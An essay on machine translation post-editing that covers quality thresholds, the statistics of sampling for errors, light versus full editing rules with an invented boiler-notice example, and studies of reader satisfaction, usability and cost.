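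It also turns evaluators' habits into policy, including any bad ones. Lommel and colleagues quote a large translation buyer that found its scoring too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. Its evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but they would fail a seven-page sample for three or four, even though the formula allowed seven. In *Rethinking LQE Metrics*, Pantcheva similarly found that reviewers in real quality reviews were less sensitive to errors in smaller samples. Lommel and colleagues now offer a scoring formula that allows fewer errors per page as the sample grows.

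This probably brings scores closer to how readers judge a long text when they read all of it. A patient who looks up one dose on page seven won't have read the earlier pages, and needs that dose to be right however long the leaflet is. The new formula is therefore sensible for general quality, but it should not replace the rule on critical errors.

### What a sample can prove

Checking every word takes a lot of work because evaluators must compare each sentence with its source and classify any errors. *XQ-MEval* (2026) describes MQM evaluation as slow and costly because it depends on experts working by hand. Under most schemes, evaluators therefore check a sample, often 500 to 5,000 words according to Lommel and colleagues, and assume the rest is similar.

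Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*, calculated how far that assumption can be trusted. They treat each sentence as either containing an error or not, and assume that errors are spread evenly. If a share *p* of the sentences contain errors, the number of sentences to check is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the factor for 95 per cent confidence. In a good translation with an error in 7 per cent of sentences, a margin of 2 percentage points requires 625 sentences, or about 10,000 words. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 2,500 sentences or 42,000 words.

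These numbers hardly depend on the size of the whole job, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A client with 100,000 words and a client with ten million need about the same sample for the same margin of error. Sampling therefore takes up a larger share of the work on a small contract than on a big one, and for a short leaflet it makes more sense to check everything.

The samples that companies use can be far too small. Gladkoff and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who checks 400 words of a 1,000-word job and finds two minor errors. That suggests about five errors in the whole job, but the true number could be anywhere from the two already found to about ten.

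The leaflets in the worked example have the same problem. Gladkoff and colleagues use an average of 17 words per sentence, which makes 2,000 words about 118 sentences. Eight errors in 118 sentences is just under 7 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the errors in the rest of the leaflets have the same mix of severities, the first score of 8 points is compatible with a true score between about 3 and 13. The leaflets passed with a limit of 10, but a different 2,000-word sample could easily have failed.

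Gladkoff and colleagues also simulated the sampling of edit distance, a measure of how much post-editors changed the raw output, and found that the margin grew rapidly below about 200 sentences. They recommend samples of more than 4,000 words. Lommel and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that one, repeat the warning and say that even 2,000 words leaves a lot of uncertainty. Yet they treat anything over about 300 words as large enough for ordinary scoring, which is hard to reconcile with their warning. The stricter view follows from the arithmetic, so a client should be wary of a pass based on a page or two.

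A contract must also settle who carries the risk of a misleading sample. In quality engineering, the producer's risk is the chance that a good delivery fails, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a bad one passes. If the sample and the whole text have the same limit, a delivery exactly at that limit will pass about half the time. A stricter limit for the sample protects the buyer, but more good deliveries will fail, and the provider will probably charge for that. Reducing both risks at once requires a larger sample.

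Critical errors are harder still, because they are rare. Suppose an evaluator checks 300 segments, which are usually sentences, and finds no critical error. If 1 per cent of all segments had one, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the result therefore rules out rates above about 1 per cent, but not lower rates. A set of leaflets with 10,000 segments could still contain around 100 critical errors.

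Dividing 3 by the number of clean segments is a quick way to get the same answer. To show that fewer than 1 segment in 1,000 has a critical error, an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean segments, or about 51,000 words. If an evaluator checks 1,000 words an hour and charges 50 euros an hour, both invented figures, the check costs about 2,550 euros. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would cost ten times as much.

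Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the evaluator recognises every critical error, which no evaluator does. It also assumes that the segments are comparable, although ISO counts a heading or even a single character as a segment. A sample full of headings would quickly appear free of errors, so the agreement should specify full sentences.

Errors may also cluster, for example because one post-editor had a bad day or the system fails on one kind of table. Gladkoff and colleagues call an even spread of errors the best case, and warn that finding clusters may take a much larger sample or a check of the whole text. The practical answer is to check every passage where a critical error is most likely to do harm, and take a random sample of the rest. In a set of leaflets, an evaluator can check every dose, warning, number, name and "not". A contract can require these checks,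 which follow Pym's advice to spend effort where the stakes are high.

The table shows what a finished threshold might look like for two texts. The limits of 28 and 5 points come from Lommel and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

| Item | Support articles, light level | Dosage leaflets, full level |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that count | Accuracy, product names | Accuracy, terminology, grammar, style, layout |
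| Points for minor, major, critical | 1, 5, 25 | 1, 5, 25 |
| Limit per 1,000 words | 28 | 5 |
| Critical errors allowed | None | None |
| Examples of critical errors | An instruction that would delete a user's data | Wrong dose, reversed instruction, missing warning |
| What the evaluator checks | 5,000 words a month, chosen at random by the client | Every dose, warning and number, and a random sample of the rest |
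| If the text fails | Provider corrects the month's articles and the client draws a new sample | Nobody publishes until a second reviewer has checked the whole text |

The last row matters because an evaluator who checks a sample finds only some of the errors. If the provider corrects only those, the pages outside the sample stay as they were.

### The reader is not at the table

The buyer and the provider usually settle these points between themselves. ISO wrote its post-editing standard for providers, clients and post-editors. ISO 5060 took four years and involved people from more than 30 countries. Balbo names providers, freelancers, industry associations, the European Commission and the European Parliament among the participants, but no organisation that represents readers. In MQM, the customer chooses the pass mark. Smartling's *What is MQM* explains that users of the translation platform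 can change the weights and the acceptable penalty points in the customer's account settings.

Patients who rely on a translated medicine leaflet have no say in how many errors are acceptable, and the definition of an error may not protect them either. ISO defines an error as a "failure to adhere to translation project specifications". Suppose the specification for a leaflet excludes layout, and a table shifts so that the adult dose appears in the column for children. The leaflet could poison a child, but under the agreed terms it would contain no errors and get full marks, because every word is accurate and layout doesn't count.

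Buyers often have good reasons to look after their readers. A software company with incomprehensible help pages will get more support calls and may lose customers. A manufacturer can be liable for an injury that a bad manual causes. These incentives probably explain why commercial translation works reasonably well even when readers don't help to agree the quality threshold. But they depend on readers being able to notice the problem, complain and go elsewhere. A patient who cannot read the original leaflet may never find out that a translation error made them ill, and an asylum seeker cannot take their case to a different asylum office.

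The three Welocalize cases also suggest what buyers think of when asked about quality. The extra requirements concerned product names, formal address and brand style, which all matter to the company's image. The cases involved software and help pages, so we can't infer from them how a hospital would negotiate. But if the negotiation starts from what the client notices, somebody has to raise the harms the client would miss.

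There are several ways to do that, and each has a cost.

An organisation or a regulator can set a minimum that no individual buyer can negotiate away. The obvious minimum is a ban on critical errors, defined by harm to people, in every text that someone may act on. This makes light post-editing more expensive because post-editors have to check more carefully, so some texts would go untranslated for lack of money. The rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, with a time limit after which someone must correct the text or take it down.

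Readers can help write the list of critical errors. Six people who use a type of leaflet could spend two hours discussing which mistakes would mislead them, which would cost 360 euros at 30 euros an hour each. The group doesn't need to meet again for each text, so if the list covers 500 leaflets, it costs 72 cents per leaflet. The cost is higher for languages where the organisation has to find and pay interpreters. Six people cannot speak for all readers, and they may miss dangers that a pharmacist would see, so the group also needs a specialist.

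Nunziatini and Marg mention that a third party sometimes does the final quality check. The client pays an extra fee, but this removes a different conflict of interest, the provider's temptation to mark its own work generously. The evaluator still applies whatever limit the buyer chose, so the buyer still needs to choose a sound one.

Publishing the threshold with the text takes almost no effort. A note could state that a person checked all the doses but only a sample of the rest. Doctors and journalists could use the note to decide what to verify. The note would help patients less, and an organisation might treat it as a reason to check less.

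Finally, readers need a way to report errors in their own language, and someone must be responsible for correcting the text within a set time. This requires staff who can read the reports, and readers won't report a fluent mistranslation that looks right to everyone. The reports are mainly useful for showing when the agreed limit was too loose.

The best use of a small budget seems to be setting a fixed minimum and having readers list the critical errors, because both take effect before anyone relies on the text. They also help the provider set a price. A provider who knows that one reversed dose will fail the whole delivery can charge for the time needed to look for it. If the buyer finds that price too high, the light level was not suitable for the text.

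## Editing to the light or the full standard

A quality threshold limits the errors in the finished text, but a post-editor still has to decide whether to change a clumsy sentence. The best-known rules for this are the TAUS guidelines of 2010. The table compares light and full post-editing. It follows O'Brien's list of the rules and adds what Hu and Cadwell, and Nunziatini and Marg, report about grammar and style.

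| What the post-editor looks at | Light | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Correct | Correct |
| Additions and omissions | None | None |
| Offensive or culturally unacceptable content | Edit it | Edit it |
| Raw output | Use as much as possible | Use as much as possible |
| Spelling | Basic rules | Basic rules |
| Grammar and syntax | May be imperfect or unusual | Correct |
| Key terms | No rule | Correct, and untranslated only if on the client's list |
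| Punctuation and hyphenation | No rule | Basic rules |
| Formatting | No rule | Correct |
| Style and flow | No changes for style alone | Fine, though perhaps not as good as a native-speaking translator's |

Under the light standard, a post-editor may leave odd grammar and stiff phrasing, but not a wrong meaning, a missing sentence or an invented one. The rule on omissions is demanding in practice because the translation alone doesn't show that a sentence is missing, so the post-editor has to go through the whole source text to find it.

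Post-editors are supposed to keep as much of the raw output as they can at both the light and the full level. O'Brien notes that many translators are tempted to delete the output and translate the sentence themselves, because they expect this to be quicker and better. Studies have found that post-editing can be faster even when translators believe it is slower.

The row on terms is the least clear. TAUS has no light rule for them, and the other guidelines that Hu and Cadwell compared conflict. Under two of them, light post-editors should not spend much time researching terms, while Densmer wants terms to be consistent. But a wrong term can also change the meaning. If a manual calls the brake fluid "coolant", the reader will pour the wrong liquid into the car. It seems safest to treat a wrong term as an error of meaning whenever it could lead a reader to do or believe something different,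 and otherwise to leave it alone in a light edit.

### A boiler notice at both levels

Suppose a landlord sends tenants a notice about boiler maintenance. The French text and its translations are invented.

| French source | Raw output | Light edit | Full edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour le bon déroulement de l'entretien, merci de couper le chauffage au moins deux heures avant. | For the good progress of the maintenance, thank you for switching off the heating at least two hours before. | *Unchanged* | For the maintenance to go smoothly, please switch off the heating at least two hours beforehand. |
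| Ne videz pas le circuit avant l'arrivée du technicien. | Drain the system before the technician arrives. | Do not drain the system before the technician arrives. | Do not drain the system before the technician arrives. |
| Il vous remettra un compte rendu à la fin de son passage. | He will give you a report at the end of his passage. | *Unchanged* | He will give you a report at the end of his visit. |

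The opening sentence is clumsy, but tenants who follow it will still switch off the heating at the right time, so the light post-editor leaves it. The sentence about draining is good English but says the opposite of the French, so the light and full post-editors both correct it.

As with the medicine instruction, an editor who saw only the English would probably do the reverse, fixing the strange thank-you and the word "passage" but leaving in the order to drain the system. The notice would then read better than the proper light edit, but a tenant who followed it could flood the flat.

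The light post-editor of this notice types only two words but still has to compare three French sentences with three English ones, as in a full edit. Light post-editing therefore saves less work than one would expect from the number of changes. If a provider offers it at a very low price, the client should ask whether the post-editors look at the source text.

Rico Pérez proposes dividing the instructions into two tasks, "check" and "correct". The translator checks the output against the source, then corrects it as far as the agreed quality requires. For the boiler notice, the check is the same at both levels and only the correction differs. Rico Pérez meant this division to replace the light and full levels, and says it still needs testing in real projects, but it is also useful for explaining a light edit to someone who thinks "light" means reading quickly.

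### Which changes are essential

O'Brien's complaint that nobody has defined an "essential" fix applies to the notice's last sentence. One light post-editor would leave "passage", because most tenants can work out that it means the visit. Another would change it, because a tenant with little English might think the technician will be waiting at the end of the corridor. "Comprehensible" is just as vague unless the client specifies who has to understand the text and how much effort that should take.

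O'Brien also asks whether anyone can do a light edit as ISO defines it, without any attempt to match a human translation. Changing "passage" to "visit" takes a second and produces a sentence that a human translator could have written, like the two quick fixes in O'Brien's sentence about pre-school teachers. O'Brien concludes that a post-editor will switch between quick and extensive edits depending on the raw sentence, and that what matters is consistent quality in the finished text.

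The level of post-editing should depend on the purpose of the text, but many people take "light" and "full" to mean amounts of work. Nunziatini and Marg describe a common version of this mistake. A company wants user reviews in Spanish and Finnish. The raw Spanish is good and the raw Finnish is poor, so someone orders light post-editing for Spanish and full post-editing for Finnish. But the reviews have the same purpose in both languages, so both need the light level, and the Finnish will take longer. Full post-editing would mean paying for polish that the Finnish readers don't need. The price should depend on the state of the raw output as well as on the level, because paying the same light rate for both languages would be unfair to the Finnish post-editor, who has more to correct.

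Translation software complicates the levels further. O'Brien explains that professionals usually work in programs that mix machine translations with sentences from a translation memory, a database of earlier translations by people. The light rules cover only the machine-translated sentences, so a post-editor has to keep track of where each sentence came from. Following the rules exactly could also leave a clumsy sentence between two polished ones.

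Professionals are also reluctant to deliver text that is merely comprehensible. Hu and Cadwell report Densmer's view that light post-editing is hard for linguists because they have to ignore minor errors. Nunziatini and Marg describe the same difficulty at Welocalize, where the main problem with post-editors is getting them to accept that some faults can stay.

More specific instructions can deal with much of this. Even "full" leaves questions open, such as whether every heading needs the same capitalisation, or whether the masculine Spanish "amigo" will do for an English "friend" who could be a woman. Nunziatini and Marg answer such questions with the list of permitted errors agreed with the client. They also call the post-editors before the work starts, explain the translation system's known weaknesses, and often follow up with a short questionnaire to check that everyone has understood.

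For the boiler notice, a light instruction could be as short as this:

- Compare every English sentence with the French.
- Correct anything that would make a tenant do the wrong thing, or do it at the wrong time.
- Check every number and every "not".
- Leave stiff phrasing and odd words if their meaning is clear from the sentence.
- If in doubt about a word, correct it when that takes a few seconds and otherwise ask.

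Two post-editors with this list might still treat "passage" differently, but either choice would be harmless. The list may also make light post-editing more acceptable to professionals, because it records that the client agreed to the clumsy sentences.

Instructions can also be hard to follow when they are long or contradictory. Rico Pérez cites one study in which some translators found their instructions cumbersome, and another in which three trainees struggled to interpret the TAUS rules, partly because the wording was contradictory. Rico Pérez recommends adding examples for each language. A few pairs of sentences marked "change this" and "leave this" would probably help more than another page of rules.

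### Whether post-editors keep to the rules

Many post-editors improve sentences even when their instructions tell them not to. In Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, ten experienced and ten novice translators corrected Greek machine translations of two short English texts. The brief was for full post-editing, but it told them to keep as much raw output as possible and to make no stylistic changes. An evaluator then judged whether each edit was correct and necessary:

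| Share of the text, per cent | Experienced | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and necessary edits | 17.7 | 11.1 |
| Unnecessary edits based on preference | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 7.7 | 12.1 |

The experienced translators broke the rule on style more often, but they found more errors and finished faster, taking about 7 minutes per text against 9 for the novices. A manager who chose translators only for leaving style alone would have hired the novices and received a worse translation. The experiment was small, with one evaluator and no dictionaries, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

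Other studies have found more over-editing. Rico Pérez cites a pilot study by Koponen and Salmi in which 34 per cent of the edits that five student translators made to Finnish machine translations were unnecessary. Such edits typically swap one synonym for another, reorder a sentence or move a comma. Most do the reader no harm, but the client pays for the time they take, and each one can introduce a new error.

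Two groups can also edit very differently under the same instructions. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied French machine translations of English research abstracts in natural language processing (NLP). The post-editors were 16 NLP experts, who were encouraged to edit translations of their own publications, and four people from a mixed group of translators, linguists, students and teachers of translation. Everyone had to make the text acceptable for a French-language journal.

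The researchers measured edit distance, here roughly the number of edits per 100 words. The experts' average was more than 10 points higher than the translators'. With output from the Commission's eTranslation system, for example, the experts averaged 24.4 and the translators 10.6.

Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have followed the usual advice to make only necessary changes, or may have lacked the specialist knowledge to see the errors. The evidence on quality at least partly supports the second explanation. In the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, 30 per cent of the items annotated in the translators' versions were machine errors they had left uncorrected, compared with 14 per cent for the experts. The raw output scored 62 out of 100, the translators' edited texts 78 and the experts' 87. However, the experts knew what they had meant to say in their own papers,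 and with only four translators, one person's mistakes could affect the group's average a lot. All the critical errors came from a single text edited by one translator.

Both groups had the same brief, so this experiment can't show whether people edit less when a client orders the light level. It does show that edit distance is poor evidence of which level a client has received. The boiler notice makes the same point:

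| Version of the notice | Changes | Words | Edit distance | Is the instruction about draining correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 2 | 40 | 5 per cent | Yes |
| Full edit | 13 | 37 | 35 per cent | Yes |
| English polished without looking at the French | 11 | 35 | 31 per cent | No |

Judged by edit distance alone, the dangerous version would pass for a thorough full edit.

Nunziatini and Marg use edit distance more carefully, comparing a post-editor's figure with those for other languages in the same project or with what is normal for that language and subject. If the distance is unusually high, they read the sentences with the most changes to see whether the edits were necessary. If it is suspiciously low, they check the quality of the whole translation more closely. In both cases, somebody reads the text before deciding that the post-editor did anything wrong.

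These comparisons work only if the post-editors use similar software. *QE4PE* (2025) tested tools that highlight words a machine translation may have got wrong. English-to-Italian post-editors who saw any kind of highlighting edited more than twice as much as those who saw none, though the other language pair showed a different trend. A jump in edit distance after a software update may therefore be due to the software rather than the post-editors' discipline.

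### When the raw output is already fluent

Rico Pérez argues that the two levels are no longer valid because neural systems now write much better than older ones. Language models have made the argument stronger. A good model would probably have begun the boiler notice with "please" and ended it with "visit". If it had still dropped the "not", the light and full edits would have been identical, each adding only "Do not".

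This is likely to happen often with fluent output. The model has already done most of the work on grammar and phrasing that separates full post-editing from light, and a post-editor must correct the remaining errors of meaning at either level. A client who pays for full post-editing of such a text may get little more than light post-editing would provide.

But the distinction still matters for some texts. Some clients want their own terms, tone and form of address, which a fluent translation can easily get wrong. In Minder and colleagues' abstracts, terminology errors made up 36 to 46 per cent of the errors in the raw output, depending on the system. Translations into languages that the systems handle badly can also still need a lot of work on grammar. It makes sense to keep the two levels for these cases, and to look at a sample of the raw output before agreeing to pay much more for full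 post-editing.

Fluency also makes the remaining errors harder to find. Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026), in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, gave 20 translation students a German news text about inflation. The students had ChatGPT translate it into Spanish and then post-edited the result. The researchers recorded 132 errors and unnecessary changes:

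- 50.8 per cent were errors that came from ChatGPT.
- 21.2 per cent were new errors that students introduced by changing something correct.
- 28.0 per cent were preferential changes, where students replaced one acceptable wording with another.

Almost half of the recorded instances were changes to text that had nothing wrong with it. The students also tended to trust fluent sentences whose meaning was slightly off. Their German was closer to lower intermediate than to the level the course aimed for, which must have made the comparison with the source harder. All 132 instances came from 12 of the 20 students, so the individual post-editor matters a great deal. This was a classroom exercise with one text of 127 words, and professionals would presumably do better. Still, it shows that people can over-edit and miss errors in the same short text.

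A result from Minder and colleagues suggests that the highest-scoring raw output may not lead to the best finished text. DeepL's raw translations scored highest, but after editing, Systran's scored slightly higher, at 89.7 compared with 84.5. Systran had made more language and terminology errors but fewer errors that changed the content. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if post-editors spot awkward French more easily than a wrong meaning.

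Since language models write so well, a provider might also have a model polish the style after a light edit and sell the result as full post-editing. But models tend to change text that could be left alone. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), models edited drafts by human translators and changed between 87 and 99 per cent of the segments, while human post-editors changed 52.2 per cent. The models also tended to keep overly literal wording and rewrite freer passages, whereas the human post-editors were more likely to revise the literal ones. The tests covered models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families, and stronger models with better instructions may show more restraint. But any sentence that a model rewrites after the light edit may have a new meaning, so a person would have to compare it with the source again. If the model rewrites nearly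 every sentence, the person would have to repeat nearly the whole check.

It would be cheaper to let the model improve the style first and have a person compare the final wording with the source once. The client would then be paying mostly for that comparison, so making the service much cheaper would mean comparing less of the text. For a long tenants' handbook, a landlord might ask someone to check only the safety instructions, dates and amounts of money. This could be reasonable, but the contract should describe it as a partial check, because under the TAUS rules a light post-editor is responsible for the meaning of every sentence.

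## Testing whether the lighter level serves its readers

A light edit can follow every instruction in the contract and still leave readers confused. The way to find out is to try the text on some of the people it is meant for. With the boiler notice, a landlord could do this in three ways:

- Tenants rate the notice, for example by scoring its clarity from 1 to 7.
- They answer comprehension questions, such as what they must not do before the technician arrives.
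- They carry out the instructions while someone watches and times them.

The version polished without looking at the French would probably get high ratings, even though it wrongly tells tenants to drain the system. The comprehension question would expose the mistake only if the correct answers came from the French. An observer with only the English would count draining the system as completing the task.

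### Ratings of four degrees of editing

The most direct comparison of light and full post-editing comes from the Netherlands. Van Egdom and Pluymaekers (2019), in *Why go the extra mile?*, took two English texts, ran them through a machine translation system into Dutch, and had translation students edit each one to four degrees:

1. Minimal editing corrects names, breaks up long sentences and removes ambiguity.
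2. Light editing also corrects grammar and vocabulary.
3. Moderate editing also corrects terminology and improves the logic and the links between sentences.
4. Full editing also improves the style and adds idiomatic phrases.

Seventy-seven potential customers of a telecommunications company read one text, which explained phishing (the use of fake messages to steal passwords and money). Eighty-one IT students and graduates read the other, which gave instructions for a software package. Each person saw only one version of the text, so each version had about 20 readers. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about the text, the company that sent it and the company's products.

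Light editing was rated better than minimal editing on all eight measures for both texts. The table shows how much the average rating changed at the next two steps. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Measure | Phishing text, light to moderate | Phishing text, moderate to full | Software text, light to moderate | Software text, moderate to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | +1.30* | −0.18 | +0.44 | +0.63 |
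| Language use | +1.60* | −0.14 | +1.19* | +0.61* |
| Style | +1.65* | −0.40 | +0.81* | +0.72* |
| Logic and terminology | +1.30* | −0.51 | +0.46 | +0.47 |
| Usability | +1.47* | −0.40 | +0.68 | +0.42 |
| Image of the sender | +1.15* | −0.43 | +0.61* | +0.23 |
| Attitude to the product | +1.30* | −0.47 | +0.77* | +0.26 |
| Intention to buy | +1.25* | −0.60 | +0.10 | +0.52 |

For the phishing text, the moderate edit made a few corrections to terms and logic in the light version. The two versions were 96 per cent the same, but readers rated the moderate one more than a point higher. The full edit rewrote much more of the style, leaving the text only 75 per cent the same as the moderate version, and did not raise the ratings further.

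For the software text, moderate editing did not significantly beat light editing on content, logic, usability or intention to buy, and full editing significantly beat moderate editing only on language use and style. But van Egdom and Pluymaekers compared each degree only with its neighbours, so these results don't show that the light version would serve IT professionals just as well. On a seven-point scale, the two steps from light to full add up to 1.10 points for usability and 1.07 for content. For the phishing text, they add up to 1.07 and 1.12. Readers of both texts therefore rated the full version about a point higher than the light one on these two measures. With 20 readers per version, a real difference can easily be split into two steps that are each too small to be significant.

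Their light degree also differs from the TAUS one. It corrects the grammar, which TAUS lets a light post-editor leave imperfect, but its instructions do not mention omissions. The results are also all opinions. Readers of the phishing text rated how far they agreed that they could now recognise phishing, but nobody tested them with a fake message.

### Following the instructions

Experiments that give people tasks come closer to real use. Most rely on an ISO definition of usability that has three parts. Effectiveness is the share of tasks that people complete, efficiency is the number they complete relative to the time they take, and satisfaction is what they report in a questionnaire. The experiments often measure effort too, using an eye tracker to count how many times people's eyes rest on the text.

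In *Does post-editing increase usability?*, Castilho, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) asked Brazilian students to set up a security program. Nine followed instructions left as raw output, and nine followed a lightly edited version. Almost everyone completed every task, but the raw group took significantly longer, and some of its members erased or moved the wrong files. This group still rated its instructions as no less comprehensible than the other group rated theirs, so neither completion rates nor comprehensibility ratings would have revealed the file errors.

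Castilho and O'Brien (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of Light Post-Editing on Usability*, then tested help pages for a spreadsheet program. Three groups of five people tried the same six tasks, such as formatting headers and inserting a pie chart, giving 30 attempts per group.

| Instructions | Tasks completed | Total time, minutes | Minutes per completed task | Median satisfaction, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
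| English original | 18 | 66 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Raw German | 17 | 94 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Lightly edited German | 23 | 99 | 4.3 | 2 |

The group reading the lightly edited translation completed 76 per cent of its tasks and the group reading the raw translation 56 per cent, but the two groups were equally dissatisfied. The lightly edited group also did better than the people reading the English original, probably because of chance rather than the translation, since one or two capable people can change the result in a group of five.

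The eye tracker's results were also hard to interpret. People usually look at a text more often when they find it difficult, but the lightly edited group looked at its instructions most often, an average of 306 times compared with 255 for the raw group. Castilho and O'Brien suspect that the raw group gave up on the instructions and searched the program's menus instead.

*Acceptability of machine-translated content* (Castilho and O'Brien, 2017) reports firmer results from a larger stage of the same research. The 63 participants, who spoke German, Chinese or Japanese, completed an average of 3.05 of the six tasks with raw output and 4.21 with lightly edited output. The improvement was largest in German, from 3.19 to 5.08, and statistically significant in all three languages, though only at a 90 per cent confidence level, which is looser than usual. Readers of the edited versions rated their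 satisfaction with the instructions slightly higher, but the difference was not significant in any language. A company that relied only on a satisfaction survey might therefore have concluded that light editing was not worth the money.

In *The impact of translation modality on user experience* (Guerberof Arenas, Moorkens and O'Brien, 2021), 84 people used Microsoft Word with menus in the published translation, raw machine translation or the original English. The number of tasks they completed did not differ significantly between versions, but people were slower and less satisfied with the raw menus. A test should therefore measure completion, time and satisfaction, and record the mistakes people make.

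These task experiments are decent evidence that light editing is better than none. But none of them included a fully edited version of the text, so they can't show whether readers would complete more tasks after a full edit.

### Choosing a version with the price attached

Two Canadian studies asked readers to choose between lightly and fully post-edited versions of a text according to which best met their needs. In *Can Machine Translation meet the needs of official language minority communities in Canada?* (2009), Bowker surveyed French speakers in Saskatchewan (Fransaskois) and English speakers in West Quebec, who compared four versions of a government web text and saw how long each had taken and what it cost. In *Investigating the usefulness of machine translation for newcomers at the public library* (2015), Bowker and Buitrago Ciro did the same with Spanish speakers in Ottawa and pages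 from the library's website, but asked them to choose both before and after seeing the time and cost.

| Version chosen, per cent | Fransaskois (104 people) | West Quebec (119) | Ottawa, price hidden (114) | Ottawa, price shown (114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 71 | 8 | 42 | 6 |
| Full post-editing | 21 | 38 | 24 | 17 |
| Light post-editing | 8 | 50 | 25 | 54 |
| Raw output | 0 | 4 | 9 | 23 |

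The two official-language communities wanted translations for different reasons. Of the Fransaskois, 77 per cent named preserving their culture, while in West Quebec the most common reason was to be more confident that they had understood the text. A clumsy translation can still help readers confirm what a French notice says, but it is a poor way to show that their language matters. Nearly half of the Fransaskois respondents also worked with language, for example as translators or teachers, and 88 per cent of these insisted on human translation, compared with 56 per cent of the others.

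In Ottawa, support for light editing doubled once people saw the price. The Spanish text was the same both times, so the increase reflects what they thought the library should spend, not how well the text served them. It is useful to ask people who share a limited budget about spending, but Bowker and Buitrago Ciro did not test whether they understood the page.

Many of these readers could also refer to the English original. Only 11 per cent of the Ottawa group wanted the Spanish because they could not understand the English. Far more wanted to read faster or to check that they had understood. People who can check the original can more easily tolerate a rough translation, so the result may not hold for readers who don't understand the English.

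### The time and cost of each level

The Canadian studies also measured how long the work took. The table gives average times and costs per 100 words, calculated from the figures in the two papers. The costs are in Canadian dollars and are based on average hourly rates from surveys of translators in 2004 and 2012.

| Level | Bowker, minutes | Bowker, dollars | Bowker and Buitrago Ciro, minutes | Bowker and Buitrago Ciro, dollars |
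|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light post-editing | 7.6 | 6.40 | 4.5 | 4.20 |
| Full post-editing | 21.5 | 18.10 | 9.3 | 8.50 |
| Translation from scratch | 33.1 | 29.80 | 13.3 | 12.50 |

The absolute times differ so much between the two studies that the proportions are more useful. Light editing took between a third and a half as long as full editing, and full editing took about two-thirds as long as translating from scratch. Only a few translators did the work, on short and fairly simple texts.

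Companies that sell translation give higher figures. According to tcworld magazine, a trade journal for technical writers, they say that a translator can lightly edit up to 20,000 words a day, compared with 2,700 words without machine translation. At the faster of the two measured speeds, a translator who worked eight hours without a break would edit about 10,700 words.

For the Ottawa library, $1,000 would pay for about 23,900 words of light editing or 11,700 of full editing. The library had fewer than 1,000 words in each of nine immigrant languages, and hundreds of thousands in English and French. Slightly awkward Spanish pages about library cards and borrowing rules would probably help newcomers more than elegant ones if the library could publish twice as many.

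The spreadsheet instructions allow a rougher comparison. The English text had 457 words, so a light edit would cost about 19 dollars at the library's rates. With the light edit, readers completed on average about one more task out of six, which is well worth the money for a page with thousands of visitors. A full edit would cost another 20 dollars, but nobody has measured how much more it would help readers.

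### Older systems and newer readers' studies

All the experiments described so far used older translation systems, mostly statistical ones, which built sentences from phrases in earlier translations and often produced broken grammar. Guerberof Arenas and colleagues cite a study in which Spanish and Chinese readers completed more tasks, worked faster and were more satisfied when a neural system had translated the text than when a statistical one had. Light edits of today's more fluent output would probably get better ratings than those in the Dutch experiment.

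Editing time may not have fallen as much. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had professionals edit neural translations from English into Czech to normal industry standards. They took roughly 10 to 20 minutes per 100 words, depending on the system. That is no faster than the full editing of Google's statistical output in Ottawa, although the Czech job included legal and financial texts. Editors made fewer changes to the output of better systems, but they did not reliably take less time. If editors now spend most of their time checking, light editing will also save less time than it did in the Canadian studies.

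Recent studies of readers have mostly looked at other questions. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) compares machine and human translations of literature, which people read in large part for its style. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) examines how people rely on imperfect translations in everyday use. The direct comparisons of light and full post-editing are therefore still largely limited to one Dutch questionnaire with two texts and the Canadian preference surveys, all of which used systems that few people would use now.

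### The missing warning

A newer system would not solve the main problem with asking readers. Suppose a leaflet for a sleeping pill warns patients not to drive the next morning, and the translation leaves the warning out. The remaining sentences are clear, so patients who cannot read the original will give the leaflet a good rating. They might even rate it higher than the correct version because it is shorter.

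*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* helps explain why such readers don't protect themselves. The people in the experiment who could not read the source language relied too much on the translations because they had no way of evaluating them and did not know what else to do, not because they were especially confident in them. Seeing the consequences of errors during the experiment made them reconsider how far to rely on translations in future, but a patient would first see those consequences on the road.

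Comprehension questions can catch the missing warning if someone who knows both languages writes them from the source text. Readers of the faulty leaflet would give wrong answers to "When can you drive after taking this pill?" Nobody would think to ask that question if they wrote from the translation, because it doesn't mention driving. But someone who reads the source closely enough to write a question about every warning could instead check the translation for each one, which is quicker and needs no patients. For this reason, clinical studies count errors by comparing the translation with the source.

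Testing on readers is most useful for problems that a bilingual checker would not notice, such as a correct instruction that people still misunderstand. An organisation that wants to compare the two levels properly should give each reader one version at random, leave out how it was made, and recruit people who cannot read the original. It also needs far more readers than most of these experiments had. If 75 per cent of people complete a task with the light version and 85 per cent with the full one, the number of readers needed for each version is about

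*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.10² ≈ 247,

where 1.96 stands for 95 per cent confidence and 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With five readers per version, a difference of this size would almost always go unnoticed, and somebody might report that light editing was just as good.

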